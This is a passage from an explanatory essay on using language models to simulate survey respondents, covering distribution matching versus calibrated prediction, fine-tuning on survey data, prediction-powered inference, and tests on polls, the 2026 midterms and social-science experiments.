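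On factual questions, the objection is simpler. Copying the public's answers would give nine users in ten the wrong number of African countries. Public opinion can sometimes be evidence about a fact, but even then the right probability is rarely the public's percentage. Suppose 100 people answer a yes/no question independently, each with a 55% chance of being right, and 60 say yes. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of yes are

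$$\left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^{60-40} \approx 55$$

which is a probability of 98%. A distributional assistant would say yes 60% of the time. If people share a misconception, their answers aren't independent and the 98% is unjustified too.

Most of these objections are much weaker if the assistant states the distribution instead of sampling an answer from it. It could tell every resident that half the city wants a broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, and explain why. Everyone then gets the same information, and no view is left out. On the factual question, the assistant can say 54 and mention, if it matters, that most people get this wrong.

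This combines Overton pluralism with a calibrated report of public opinion. Sorensen and colleagues propose something similar to prevent false balance, where an assistant gives a fringe view and a common one equal weight. They suggest showing how much support or certainty each answer has, though they note that the models of 2024 struggled to do this. The stated figures can still be wrong or out of date, and a reader may take the largest one as a recommendation. Any report of a poll can have these problems, but a user can check a stated percentage against a source, which they can't do with a random draw.

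### Whose frequencies?

Someone also has to choose which population the assistant should match. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target should be for a general assistant such as ChatGPT and leave the question open. When asked to choose between democracy and the economy, an assistant matched to the US would favour the economy in 41% of its replies, and one matched to Russia would do so in 83%.

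Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, add that the figures for any population change over time and reflect its inequalities. They conclude that choosing and weighting populations is a policy decision that can't be left to statistics. They suggest showing users which groups contributed to an answer and letting them select another population. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) favours a market of varied systems under different authorities over one model that represents everybody. No single company would then have to choose for the whole world, although each operator would still have to choose for its own users.

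The October 2026 survey by Wu and Bodhwani makes this choice explicit. They classify work on pluralistic alignment by its objective and, separately, by its human reference, meaning the people whose answers define success. Of the 70 works they reviewed, only 29 specified an objective and tied it to human data clearly enough to classify. Some of those had several targets, which gives 38 entries:

| Objective | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
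|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

None of the works classified in the survey tested whether a model covers the views that people in a particular country or group consider reasonable. Wu and Bodhwani stress that zero counts like this one depend on the survey's selection rules, so such work may exist outside it.

They also explain that a model's answers can be close to a population's overall and still leave out a minority view. If people split 70/20/10 and a model splits 70/30/0, the total variation distance is only 0.1, but the view held by one person in ten never appears. They recommend checking for missing answers as well as measuring the overall distance. They distinguish describing opinion from deciding what to do with it. A tool that estimates public opinion should keep the real frequencies, whereas one that helps citizens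 deliberate may give neglected arguments more room.

### How closely can developers match a population?

Demographic Pluralism, a method Wu and colleagues published in September 2026, needs no survey answers. For each question and country, a language model selects relevant traits from a fixed list, always including age and gender. The method combines these traits into groups, and a model writes a persona and several perspectives for each group. A model then gives a probability for every answer from each perspective, and the method averages the results.

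Wu and colleagues tested this on 28,763 question-country pairs from GlobalOpinionQA. They compared it with naming the country in the prompt and with Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that averages the answers of models fine-tuned on different communities' texts. The figures are Jensen–Shannon distances (the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence), so lower is better.

| Model | Country in prompt | Modular Pluralism | Demographic Pluralism, weighted by population | Demographic Pluralism, equal weights |
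|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.322 | 0.329 | 0.288 | 0.287 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.418 | 0.337 | 0.275 | 0.267 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.391 | 0.355 | 0.275 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.408 | 0.337 | 0.284 | 0.276 |

The improvement is consistent, but the remaining error is large. A distance of 0.27 separates a 50/50 split from one of about 80/20, or 85/15 if the calculation used natural logarithms. The models are also small and far weaker than the best of December 2026.

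Equal weights did slightly better than population weights, even though population weighting would be exact if the model represented each group accurately and the weights were correct. This points to errors in one or both. Wu and colleagues found larger errors for groups with more weight. Their weights are also approximate, because they multiply the separate shares for age, religion and so on as if these traits were unrelated. The result therefore doesn't justify weighting every group equally. As Wu and Bodhwani point out, equal weighting depends on how someone draws the groups, since splitting one in two can double its influence.

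Training on survey answers can produce better or much worse results. On held-out questions, Mistral-7B scored 0.217 (lower is better) with a fine-tuning method by Cao and colleagues, compared with 0.292 for Demographic Pluralism. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.539 with the same method, worse than the 0.394 it scored when the prompt named the country.

In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2 1B, a very small model, to reproduce the human percentages in OpinionQA, using the log score as the training objective. On questions the model hadn't seen, the average Wasserstein distance fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Using a single adjusted temperature for all questions reduced it only to 0.17. In another experiment, training on one topic improved the match on almost every other topic. The largest gains were between related subjects, such as from politics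 or Covid-19 to trust in institutions.

However, the model trained on OpinionQA became less accurate on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in almost all of the 15 subjects Jo plotted. Its probabilities also became more evenly spread, but that alone couldn't have lowered its score, because Jo counted only the most likely option. The training must also have changed which option came first. Learning to divide its answers on matters of opinion therefore made the model worse at factual questions, which is a serious drawback for an assistant. The loss might be smaller in a large model.

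Jo also trained the model on open-ended questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as what people read besides books, each with answers from 100 people. The total variation distance on unseen questions fell only from about 0.74 to 0.67. This time the MMLU scores rose, but the model left about a third of its short stories unfinished and told jokes without their punchlines.

A developer can avoid such side effects by leaving the model unchanged and correcting its output. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* describes a regression, fitted to human answers, that adjusts the percentages a model produces. Across three surveys and the strongest model from each of five families, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.2 90B, the correction raised the average alignment score, which is based on Wasserstein distance and runs from 0 to 100. The average rose from 64.0 to 84.6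 for distributions built from single answers and from 80.1 to 85.1 for stated distributions. One to ten human distributions were enough to fit a correction, though it made the match worse for some demographic groups.

Part of this gain may have little to do with the models. On the World Values Survey, without demographic information in the prompt, nine of the fifteen corrected scores are exactly 80.3, although the scores before correction ranged from 46.5 to 75.3. In these cases, the regression probably gave every option the same share regardless of the model's output. A developer should check that a corrected distribution is more accurate than an even split before crediting the model for it.

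## Can one simulator meet both standards?

In the town with the rent cap, a simulator that output probabilities of 90% for renters and 30% for owners met both standards. The standards conflicted only when it had to turn each probability into a yes or a no. The natural design is therefore to have the model output a probability for every possible answer and use ordinary software to draw an answer if somebody needs one.

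### Predict first, draw afterwards

Researchers already use prompts for the first step. In *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026), GPT-5-mini receives a persona and a question with four ordered options, and returns a probability for each. The prompt includes instructions not to assume that the persona always answers the same way, and to avoid probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 in most cases. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) uses a similar prompt for groups, which requires whole percentages that sum to 100.

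The researcher then scores the probabilities against real people's answers with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. Telling the model to avoid 0 and 1 adds variety whether or not people disagree, and the score shows whether this improves the predictions.

Finally, a random-number generator draws the answers from the probabilities, so the model's inability to sample no longer matters. The probabilities remain available, so a company can use them to decide which customers to call, while an analyst who needs a complete set of individual answers can use the draws. Someone who only wants the share of yes answers can average the probabilities instead, which avoids the sampling noise.

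If the probabilities are calibrated, their average equals the true share. The shares within groups can still be wrong, as they were for the calibrated simulator that gave everyone in the town a 60% probability.

This design can't correct wrong probabilities. It also doesn't make a person's answers consistent with each other. Once the persona is fixed, it draws the answer to each question independently, so the same simulated woman might say she is very satisfied with her life and also very unhappy.

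### Training on survey results

Developers can improve the probabilities by fine-tuning a model on past surveys, and one training objective serves both standards. Suppose a share $p_k$ of a group chose option $k$ and the model gives that option a probability $q_k$. The average log score over the group's members is

$$-\sum_k p_k \ln q_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) + H(p)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how divided the group is, and training the model can't change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero only if the model's distribution equals the group's. So the group's distribution is the best possible forecast for individual members, given only their group.

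*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) trained models to minimise this divergence on 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, using each question's answers from 22 groups, such as Southerners, Republicans or people with a college degree. It then tested the models on OpinionQA, whose topics partly differ, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey. The figures are average Wasserstein distances from the groups' answers.

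| Source of the distribution | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Even split over the options | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama-2-7B, prompt only | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama-3-70B, prompt only | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama-3-70B, fine-tuned | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Resampled human respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

On OpinionQA, fine-tuning closed 47% of the gap between the prompted Llama-2-7B and the resampled humans. For groups absent from the training data, such as people aged 18 to 29, it closed about 43% to 45%. The model had also learned to use the group label. After training on only two levels of education, its predictions for other levels differed more when the levels were further apart, as people's answers do. The original model showed no such pattern.

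More training data would help, but with diminishing returns. A quarter of the training set gave 72% to 78% of the improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would bring Mistral-7B's distance down to 0.07, still more than twice the human figure. At about 20 surveys a year, Pew would need over 60 years to ask that many questions. Each training group was also defined by only one trait, so the study doesn't show how well the method works for combinations such as young Black Republicans.

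Other tests are less encouraging. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* reports how models trained on the same data set answered three further questions. On two opinion questions, the average error in the mean answer was about the same as with a plain demographic prompt (45% versus 48%, and 33% versus 31%). On daily calorie intake, which is nothing like the training questions, the error was 181%, versus 88% with the plain prompt. The four models were small, and their answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which would have distorted even correct probabilities.

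In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of training on countries' answers to the World Values Survey. They measured fit as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Training raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's score from 0.613 to 0.823 across tests on new countries, new questions or both. The trained model scored 0.88 to 0.89 on familiar questions in new countries but only about 0.78 on new questions, the kind a pollster would most want to simulate.

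Much of the gain came from learning how people in general spread their answers over a survey's options, rather than from learning about particular countries. When Cao and colleagues replaced the country in the prompt with a random one, the fine-tuned model still scored 0.786, keeping more than four-fifths of the improvement. Some of the gain may also have come from undoing the effects of post-training, since the base version of the same model scored 0.765 before any fine-tuning. Even after fine-tuning, the models' predictions differed less from country to country than people's answers did. Cao and colleagues advised against relying on such simulations at the time, and the later test on GlobalOpinionQA, where their method made Qwen2.5-7B much worse, supports that advice.

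### Keeping one person's answers together

As with credit-card debt and car loans, a model can get the percentages right for every question but get the overlap between the answers wrong. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026) gives an extreme example with two yes/no questions. In one population, half the people say yes to both and half say no to both. In another, everyone says yes to exactly one question, half to each. Both questions get 50% yes in both populations, but no one in the first population gives the same pair of answers as anyone in the second.

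Their method, published in September 2026, fine-tunes two versions of a language model. The first predicts the answer to a single question from a person's background, and learns how common each answer is. The second also sees the person's answers to earlier questions, in random order, so it learns which answers go together. The second version fills out 16 complete questionnaires for each background. The method then weights these questionnaires so that their totals match the rates the first version predicts, and draws whole questionnaires according to the weights, without changing any individual answer.

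Suppose the generated questionnaires ask whether people are satisfied with their lives and whether they are happy. In the questionnaires, 50% are satisfied and 40% are happy, while the single-question model predicts 60% and 50%. The table shows the questionnaires before and after weighting, and the results if software drew the two answers separately at the predicted rates.

| | Generated questionnaires | After weighting | Separate draws |
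|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied and happy | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Satisfied only | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Happy only | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Neither | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| All satisfied | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| All happy | 40% | 50% | 50% |

Here each questionnaire starts with a weight of 3/4, which the method multiplies by 4/3 for every yes. The final weight is 4/3 for a questionnaire with two yeses, 1 for one with a single yes, and 3/4 for one with none. The reweighted table has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the generated questionnaires of all tables with the required totals, so mathematicians call the step a projection. Software finds the weights by adjusting them to match the totals for one question at a time, repeating until all the totals fit.

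The projection preserves the odds ratio, a measure of association, because the weights cancel out of it. Among the generated questionnaires, the odds of being happy are 30 to 20 for satisfied people and 10 to 40 for the rest, a ratio of 6. After weighting, they are 40 to 20 and 10 to 30, again a ratio of 6. With separate draws the ratio is 1, which means there is no association. The projection also preserves any error in the generated association, and it can make the result worse if the predicted rates are less accurate than those of the generated questionnaires.

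Huang and colleagues tested the method on the European Social Survey's questions about values and on an international survey of teachers. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B on new questions about values in new countries. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer a set of related questions. Lower errors are better.

| Method | Divergence, single questions | Divergence, sets of related questions | Error in Cronbach's alpha |
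|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.470 |
| Fine-tuned, questions answered separately | 0.038 | 0.061 | 0.378 |
| Fine-tuned, questions answered in a fixed order | 0.054 | 0.075 | 0.099 |
| Both models and projection | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.078 |

The combined method had the lowest errors in the last two columns in all twelve of the study's comparisons, which also covered Ministral-3-8B. Nearly all the improvement in alpha came from showing the model its earlier answers. In a test on new questions in familiar countries, the error in alpha was 0.363 when the model answered questions separately, 0.076 when it completed whole questionnaires, and 0.078 after projection. But projection improved the other two measures in that test, for example reducing the error on sets of related questions from 0.028 to 0.022.

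These measures all compare populations, so they show better distribution matching but not whether a generated questionnaire resembles the answers of the person whose background the model received. The method also needs survey data in which the same people answered many questions. The full version used data from 28,268 people. With data from 1,000, the method still reproduced alpha well (an error of 0.066), but its divergence on single questions was 0.054, no better than when the questions were answered separately.

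### Correcting an estimate with real answers

None of this training guarantees the right total on a new question. A researcher who can ask some real people can correct the total directly with prediction-powered inference, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023.

Suppose a simulator predicts the answers of a very large number of adults, and 62% of the predictions are yes. A researcher then asks a random sample of these adults the same question, and 55% say yes. The simulator had predicted 60% for this sample, so it overstated the yes share by 5 points. Subtracting 5 points from 62% gives an estimate of 57% for the full group.

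The same sum can be written as 55% plus the difference between 62% and 60%, which shows how the simulation can improve on the plain human figure. Its predictions suggest that the sample happened to contain a slightly smaller share of people inclined to say yes than the population does, so the estimate moves up.

How far it should move depends on how good the predictions are. Let $\bar Y$ be the average human answer in the sample, $\bar F_{\text{sample}}$ the average prediction for the same people, $\bar F_{\text{all}}$ the average prediction for everybody, and $\lambda$ the weight on the simulation:

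$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,\big(\bar F_{\text{all}} - \bar F_{\text{sample}}\big)$$

In the example this is 55% plus $\lambda$ times 2 points. For any fixed weight, the estimate is right on average, however biased the simulator is, because the bias appears in both averages and cancels. With unlimited predictions, $\bar F_{\text{all}}$ has no sampling error. If $n$ people answer, the variance of the estimate is

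$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y - \lambda F)}{n} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,F) + \lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(F)}{n}$$

This is smallest when $\lambda = \mathrm{Cov}(Y,F)/\mathrm{Var}(F)$. Substituting that weight, and writing $r$ for the correlation between people's answers and the predictions, gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)\,(1-r^2)}{n}$$

A purely human sample would need $n/(1-r^2)$ people to be equally precise, a number called the effective sample size. At a correlation of 0.2, about what the digital twins achieved in the mega-study, the effective sample size is 4% larger than the real sample. At 0.55 it is 43% larger. A poll with a margin of error of 3 points on this question needs about 1,060 people, so the simulator would save about 40 interviews at a correlation of 0.2 and about 320 at 0.55.

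If the predictions are as spread out as the answers and $r = 0.2$, the best weight is 0.2 and the estimate in the example is 55.4%, not 57%. Full weight would make the variance 1.6 times what it is without simulation, which would reduce the effective size of the human sample by 38%. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* reports similar average losses of 32% to 43% for corrections with full weight.

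The gain in precision about the population depends only on how well the predictions distinguish between people. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) points out that a simulator that predicts the exact population average for everybody contributes nothing. A simulator whose predictions are all too high by the same amount is as useful as a perfect one, because the human sample reveals the error. Shuffled answers match the population's distribution perfectly but are useless here, because they have almost no correlation with each person's real answer.

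For the same reason, a researcher should correct with the stated probabilities rather than with draws. In the town, the true probabilities for renters and owners correlate at 0.61 with people's answers, so correcting with them makes the effective sample 60% larger. A single draw per person correlates at 0.375, which makes it only 16% larger.

### What the correction costs and assumes

Measured gains have been small. Ye and Yoganarasimhan used GPT-4o's predictions for Twin-2K-500 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's for a large 2024 US election survey. With the same number of respondents for every question, the correction reduced the mean squared error by 3.6% in the first data set and 1.5% in the second. The best weight was zero for 26 of 68 questions in the first and 40 of 133 in the second.

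They gained more by changing how many people answered each question. If $A$ is the variance that remains after the correction, the best number of respondents is proportional to $\sqrt{A}$ when all questions cost the same and matter equally. A question with four times the remaining variance should get twice as many respondents. Nobody knows $A$ before a survey, so they used earlier surveys to predict it from the question's wording. This raised the total reductions to 11.4% and 10.5%. Some of the extra gain may not need a language model, because a pollster can already assign more respondents to questions that are likely to divide the public.

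*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* reports that 100 human answers cut the average error in the estimates from 35–86% to 3–5%. Most of this improvement came from the human answers, which would have given an unbiased estimate without the simulation. The average weight on the simulation was between 0.05 and 0.3, and the effective sample size grew by 1% to 7% on average. The largest gain, 14%, was for calorie intake.

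The method rests on several assumptions:

- The people who answer must be a random sample of the population, or the researcher must know each person's chance of selection. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a way to reweight the sample when these chances are unknown, but it needs a correct model of either selection or the answers.
- The profiles given to the simulator must represent the same population.
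- The simulator must not have learned from the answers used to correct it.
- The sample must be large enough to estimate the weight, and the simulated pool much larger still. With $N$ predictions, the variance has an extra term, $\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(F)/N$.

Each new question also needs new human answers. *Large Language Models* (2024), an econometric framework for using such models in research, therefore concludes that simulated subjects can amplify a human sample but not fully replace it. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) extends the argument to experiments, where a biased simulation can still be useful if adding it to a small human sample improves the estimate of a treatment's effect.

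The correction fixes one number, such as an average, and leaves the simulated answers as they were. It may not correct the same number for subgroups. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, shifting every simulated calorie figure by the same correction reduced the error in six of seven groups but raised it among women, from 4.6% to 7.3%.

Correcting individual predictions requires a different method. In *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, Jiang and Liu (2026) ask a model the same question several times and train a small network to predict the person's real answer from all the replies. Several replies provide information that one reply lacks, such as how much the model's answers vary. The method reduced individual error by 24% on Twin-2K-500 and 27% on OpinionQA compared with uncorrected answers. This is an easy baseline to beat, though, because almost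 any method fitted to human data will at least remove an average error.

### Prompting, training and correcting from one small pilot

*Beyond the Mean* compares ways a researcher can use a few dozen human answers. It uses a South Korean survey from May 2020, in which 1,466 people rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false claims about Covid-19. The researchers treated 74 of them as a pilot and tried to reproduce the answers of the other 1,392.

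They summarised each person by a discernment score, the average rating of the true claims minus that of the false ones, and checked the simulations in three ways. Structural fidelity is how well a simulation reproduces the relationships between discernment and twelve traits, such as age and faith in intuition. Marginal fidelity is how close the distribution of simulated scores is to the human one, measured by Wasserstein distance. Individual fidelity is how well each simulated score matches the real person's. Higher values are better in the structure and correlation columns, and lower values are better in the others.

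| Method | Structure | Distance between distributions | Individual correlation | Average individual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, all claims at once | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| Prompt, one claim at a time | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Prompt with five pilot respondents, all at once | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Prompt with five pilot respondents, one at a time | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
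| Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to write the answer | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-8B fine-tuned with a classifier | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.61 |

The fine-tuned model with a classifier, a small added network that chooses among the possible answers, did best on three of the four measures and nearly matched the best on the fourth. So one simulator can do comparatively well on both standards. But its lead is clear only for the distribution, because its uncertainty intervals for structure and correlation overlap those of the simple prompt that asked about one claim at a time. Fine-tuning the same model to write its answer as text worked much worse, though each version was trained only once, so the difference could be partly luck.

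The classifier did well overall but poorly among the 215 conservatives. Its structural score for them was 0.40 instead of 0.85, although the interval runs from 0.00 to 0.65.

The correction made the worst simulation more accurate and the best one less accurate. On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated the false claims 2.04 on average. The prompt that presented all the claims at once gave 1.77 before correction and 2.12 after. The prompt that included five pilot respondents and presented one claim at a time went from 2.02 to 2.11, further from the human average. All four prompts ended up at 2.11 or 2.12, probably because the correction mostly reproduced the average of the 74 pilot respondents, including its sampling error.

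Correction did almost nothing for the fine-tuned models because they had been trained on the pilot data. A model that has memorised those 74 people's answers makes no errors on them, so there is no measured bias to correct, however wrong the model is about everyone else. Correction therefore requires human answers that weren't used for training.

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* tested how to divide 1,000 human answers about diet between fine-tuning and correction. The error in the estimated average was lowest with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. Using more answers for fine-tuning increased the effective sample size but made the estimates more biased and less stable.

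## Which standard does each use of a simulated population need?

The purpose of a simulation determines whether a developer should tune it for more accurate totals or for better individual predictions. Prolific, a company that recruits people for surveys, questioned 996 Americans about politics and consumer choices and then tried to reproduce their answers with language models. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, the method that was worst at reproducing the distribution of answers was among the best at picking the most popular answer. A client choosing between three slogans could use that method, but it wouldn't suit a pollster who needs to know what share of people gave each answer.

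### Opinion polling

A pollster wants to know how common each opinion is now, overall and in every group the poll reports. This calls for distribution matching, with the strong version applied to the reported groups. But a poll is also supposed to be a measurement, and a simulation doesn't become a measurement just because its frequencies match the population's.

Recht distinguishes measuring something that exists from forecasting something that hasn't happened yet. Officials will eventually count the ballots in an election, so a forecaster can use any method that predicts the count, even one without interviews. Nobody will ever count the people who "would vote for her today", and it is less clear what that number refers to. Predicting what a poll would find, however accurately, is still prediction rather than measurement. Recht calls language models "excellent" at prediction and says the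 academic dispute is about measurement.

One reply is that polls have become predictions too. Recht accepts part of this, since pollsters use predictive models to adjust for people who don't answer. Strength In Numbers' *All polls are models now* (2026) makes the case in detail. Pew's telephone response rate fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018, and even the most rigorous surveys now get answers from only 1.6% to 3.4% of the people they approach, so pollsters depend heavily on weighting. In one set of interviews from May to July 2026, the Democrats' lead in the race for Congress ranged from 7.1 to 9.2 points under equally defensible choices of party weights. G. Elliott Morris, who wrote the article, buys polling from Verasight and co-writes its tests of simulated respondents.

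The reply is right about how much modelling a poll contains, but people still supply the answers. A weighted poll estimates

$$\hat\theta = \sum_g W_g\,\bar Y_g$$

where $W_g$ is the share of group $g$ in the population and $\bar Y_g$ is the average answer of the group's members who took part. The pollster models the shares. A silicon sample replaces $\bar Y_g$ with a prediction as well. Suppose that young men are 10% of the population and that 20% of them turn against a policy they used to support. The poll's estimate of support will fall by about 2 points, provided that the young men who respond are like those who don't. The simulated figure won't move unless the developer retrains the model or changes the prompt. Nate Silver makes a similar argument in *AI polls are fake polls*, an April 2026 article on the forecasting site Silver Bulletin: a model may estimate the views of a hard-to-reach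 group well and still miss a shift in them.

A poll can be a bad measurement if the people who respond differ from those who don't. In 2020, the American National Election Study put Joe Biden 11.2 points ahead before an election that he won by 4.5, because Trump supporters were less likely to take part than other people with the same demographics. A simulation may sometimes come closer to the truth, but this is least likely when something new has happened. THESEUS, the simulator that came within about two points on presidential approval, made its largest error on how much people had heard about the US strike in Venezuela in January 2026, which took place after its model's training. When Verasight added current news to the prompts, the results got worse on most questions, because the simulated respondents treated the national figures in the news summary as instructions and gave more uniform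 answers.

Readers also need to know whether a number comes from surveying people or from simulating them. In March 2026, the news site Axios reported that most people trust their own doctors and nurses, without mentioning that the responses came from language models run by a company called Aaru.

### Election forecasting

An election forecaster needs a probability for each possible result, or a range for the margin, that proves right as often as stated. This is calibrated prediction where each case is an election rather than a voter. Simulating voters is only one way to produce the forecast, and errors about individual voters don't matter if they cancel out.

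The US midterms of November 2026 allowed researchers to test simulated voters on results that no model could have seen in training. *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) gave its personas biographies, memories of major events and, in some cases, news to read before they decided whether and how to vote. In one simulated week of the House campaign, the Democrats led by 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. The extra detail had moved the estimate in the same direction as the polls, towards the Democrats, but too far. The study compared its estimate with polls rather than the final result, so it doesn't settle how well the method predicts elections.

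Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* does use election results, though preliminary ones. Researchers at Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, created 1,000 personas for each of 14 competitive Senate races. They drew the personas from tables of each state's population, which they had adjusted to match the 2024 election result and national figures on party identification. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol estimated each persona's probability of voting for each candidate. The researchers fixed the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day.

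| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Much of the error was a lean shared across the races. The mean squared error is the square of the average lean plus the variance around it, so without the lean the errors would have been about 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls. But a forecaster couldn't have removed the lean in advance, because its direction isn't predictable. Verasight's personas were on average 1.9 points more Republican than the polls, while those of Jonaitis and colleagues were 10 points more Democratic. Adjusting the personas to the 2024 result may have contributed to Verasight's lean, since opinion had moved towards the Democrats by 2026.

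The same national mood affects all fourteen races held on one day, so they provide much less evidence about a forecaster's accuracy than fourteen separate elections would. A single race provides almost none. On 2 November 2024, Aaru gave Kamala Harris a 50.5% chance of becoming president and Silver Bulletin gave her 48.2%. She lost, so their Brier scores were 0.26 and 0.23, but that difference is almost no help in judging which forecaster is better.

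The size of a simulator's past errors matters more than the number of personas when a forecaster turns a simulated lead into a probability. Suppose a candidate leads by 4 points among 1,000 personas. Treating the personas as randomly chosen voters gives her about a 90% chance of winning. If the simulator's errors follow a bell curve with the standard deviation of 8.3 points found in the Senate races, her chance is only about 69%. One of Aaru's founders defended its 2024 forecasts as within the margin of error, but that margin measures the error from sampling people at random, and Aaru did not sample any people.

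### Predicting the results of experiments

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign some people to a treatment, such as a persuasive message, and compare their average outcome with that of the others. They want to know beforehand which treatments are worth testing. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, used GPT-4 to simulate participants in 70 survey experiments testing 469 effects on 119,330 Americans. The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation remained high for studies that were unpublished when the model's training ended. It was lower in a second collection of 15 very large studies, though still comparable to that of pooled experts.

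A simulator can achieve this despite the failures described in earlier sections, because the average effect is a difference between two averages. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the true averages with and without the treatment, and $b_1$ and $b_0$ the simulator's errors in them. The simulated effect is

$$(\mu_1 + b_1) - (\mu_0 + b_0) = (\mu_1 - \mu_0) + (b_1 - b_0)$$

Suppose a message raises support for a policy from 40% to 45%, and the simulation has it rising from 60% to 65%. Both simulated levels are wrong by 20 points, but the 5-point effect is right. The effect is the difference between the average answers in the two arms of the experiment, so a simulator doesn't have to match the spread of answers or any individual's answer. It can give everyone within an arm the same rating and still get the effect right. In Peng and colleagues' mega-study, even the model with no information about the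 participants picked up some of the differences between versions of a question.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also found that the simulated effects were systematically too large. They don't explain why in their abstract, but too little variety in the simulated responses can inflate effects in at least two ways. One arises when researchers divide an effect by the standard deviation of the outcome, as they often do to compare studies. If a real effect of 5 rating points comes with a standard deviation of 20, the standardised effect is 0.25. A simulation with the right effect but half the standard deviation gives 0.5.

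Sharpened probabilities can also enlarge the effect itself. At a temperature of 0.5, a rise from 45% to 55% becomes a rise from 40% to 60%. Near the ends of the scale, the same setting shrinks the effect, so a rise from 5% to 10% becomes a rise of less than one point. Lost variety should therefore inflate effects mainly where opinion is divided.

Even a simulator with realistic variety will tend to overstate its largest effects, because some of them look large only through error. If simulated effects $f$ have a correlation $r$ with the true effects $\tau$, the best multiplier for a simulated effect's distance from the average is

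$$r\,\frac{\sigma_\tau}{\sigma_f}$$

If simulated and real results have a correlation of 0.8 and equal spreads, a researcher should shrink each simulated result's distance from the mean by a fifth. Shrinking doesn't change the correlation, so a high correlation can't show that the simulated results are the right size.

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans that economists had registered before their studies. She asked the models to predict each effect directly, without simulating participants, and to give a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. To minimize the chance that a model remembered the results, she used only papers whose results became public after its knowledge cutoff. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers from May 2026 onwards. The figures below are in standard deviations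 of the outcome or squared standard deviations.

| Forecast | Median absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.035 |
| No effect | – | 0.040 |

The forecasts had about 40% less squared error than predicting the average effect of the other papers. The ranges contained 75% to 83% of the results for five of the six models Vivalt tested, and 65% for the oldest, GPT-5.1. The models also gave wider ranges for effects that turned out to be harder to predict, whereas a forecaster like Gneiting and colleagues' climatological one could contain the right share of results by giving the same wide range every time. The forecast sizes were only slightly too extreme. For the three newest models, regressing the reported effects on the forecasts gave a slope between 0.86 and 0.90, so an effect forecast to be 0.10 larger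 than another was on average about 0.09 larger.

This is some of the clearest evidence that a language model can meet the standard of calibrated prediction on a social question, but it comes from a selected set of studies. Vivalt dropped about half of the candidate forecasts because the published result didn't match the registered question closely enough, and she favoured studies with detailed plans, which may be easier to forecast.

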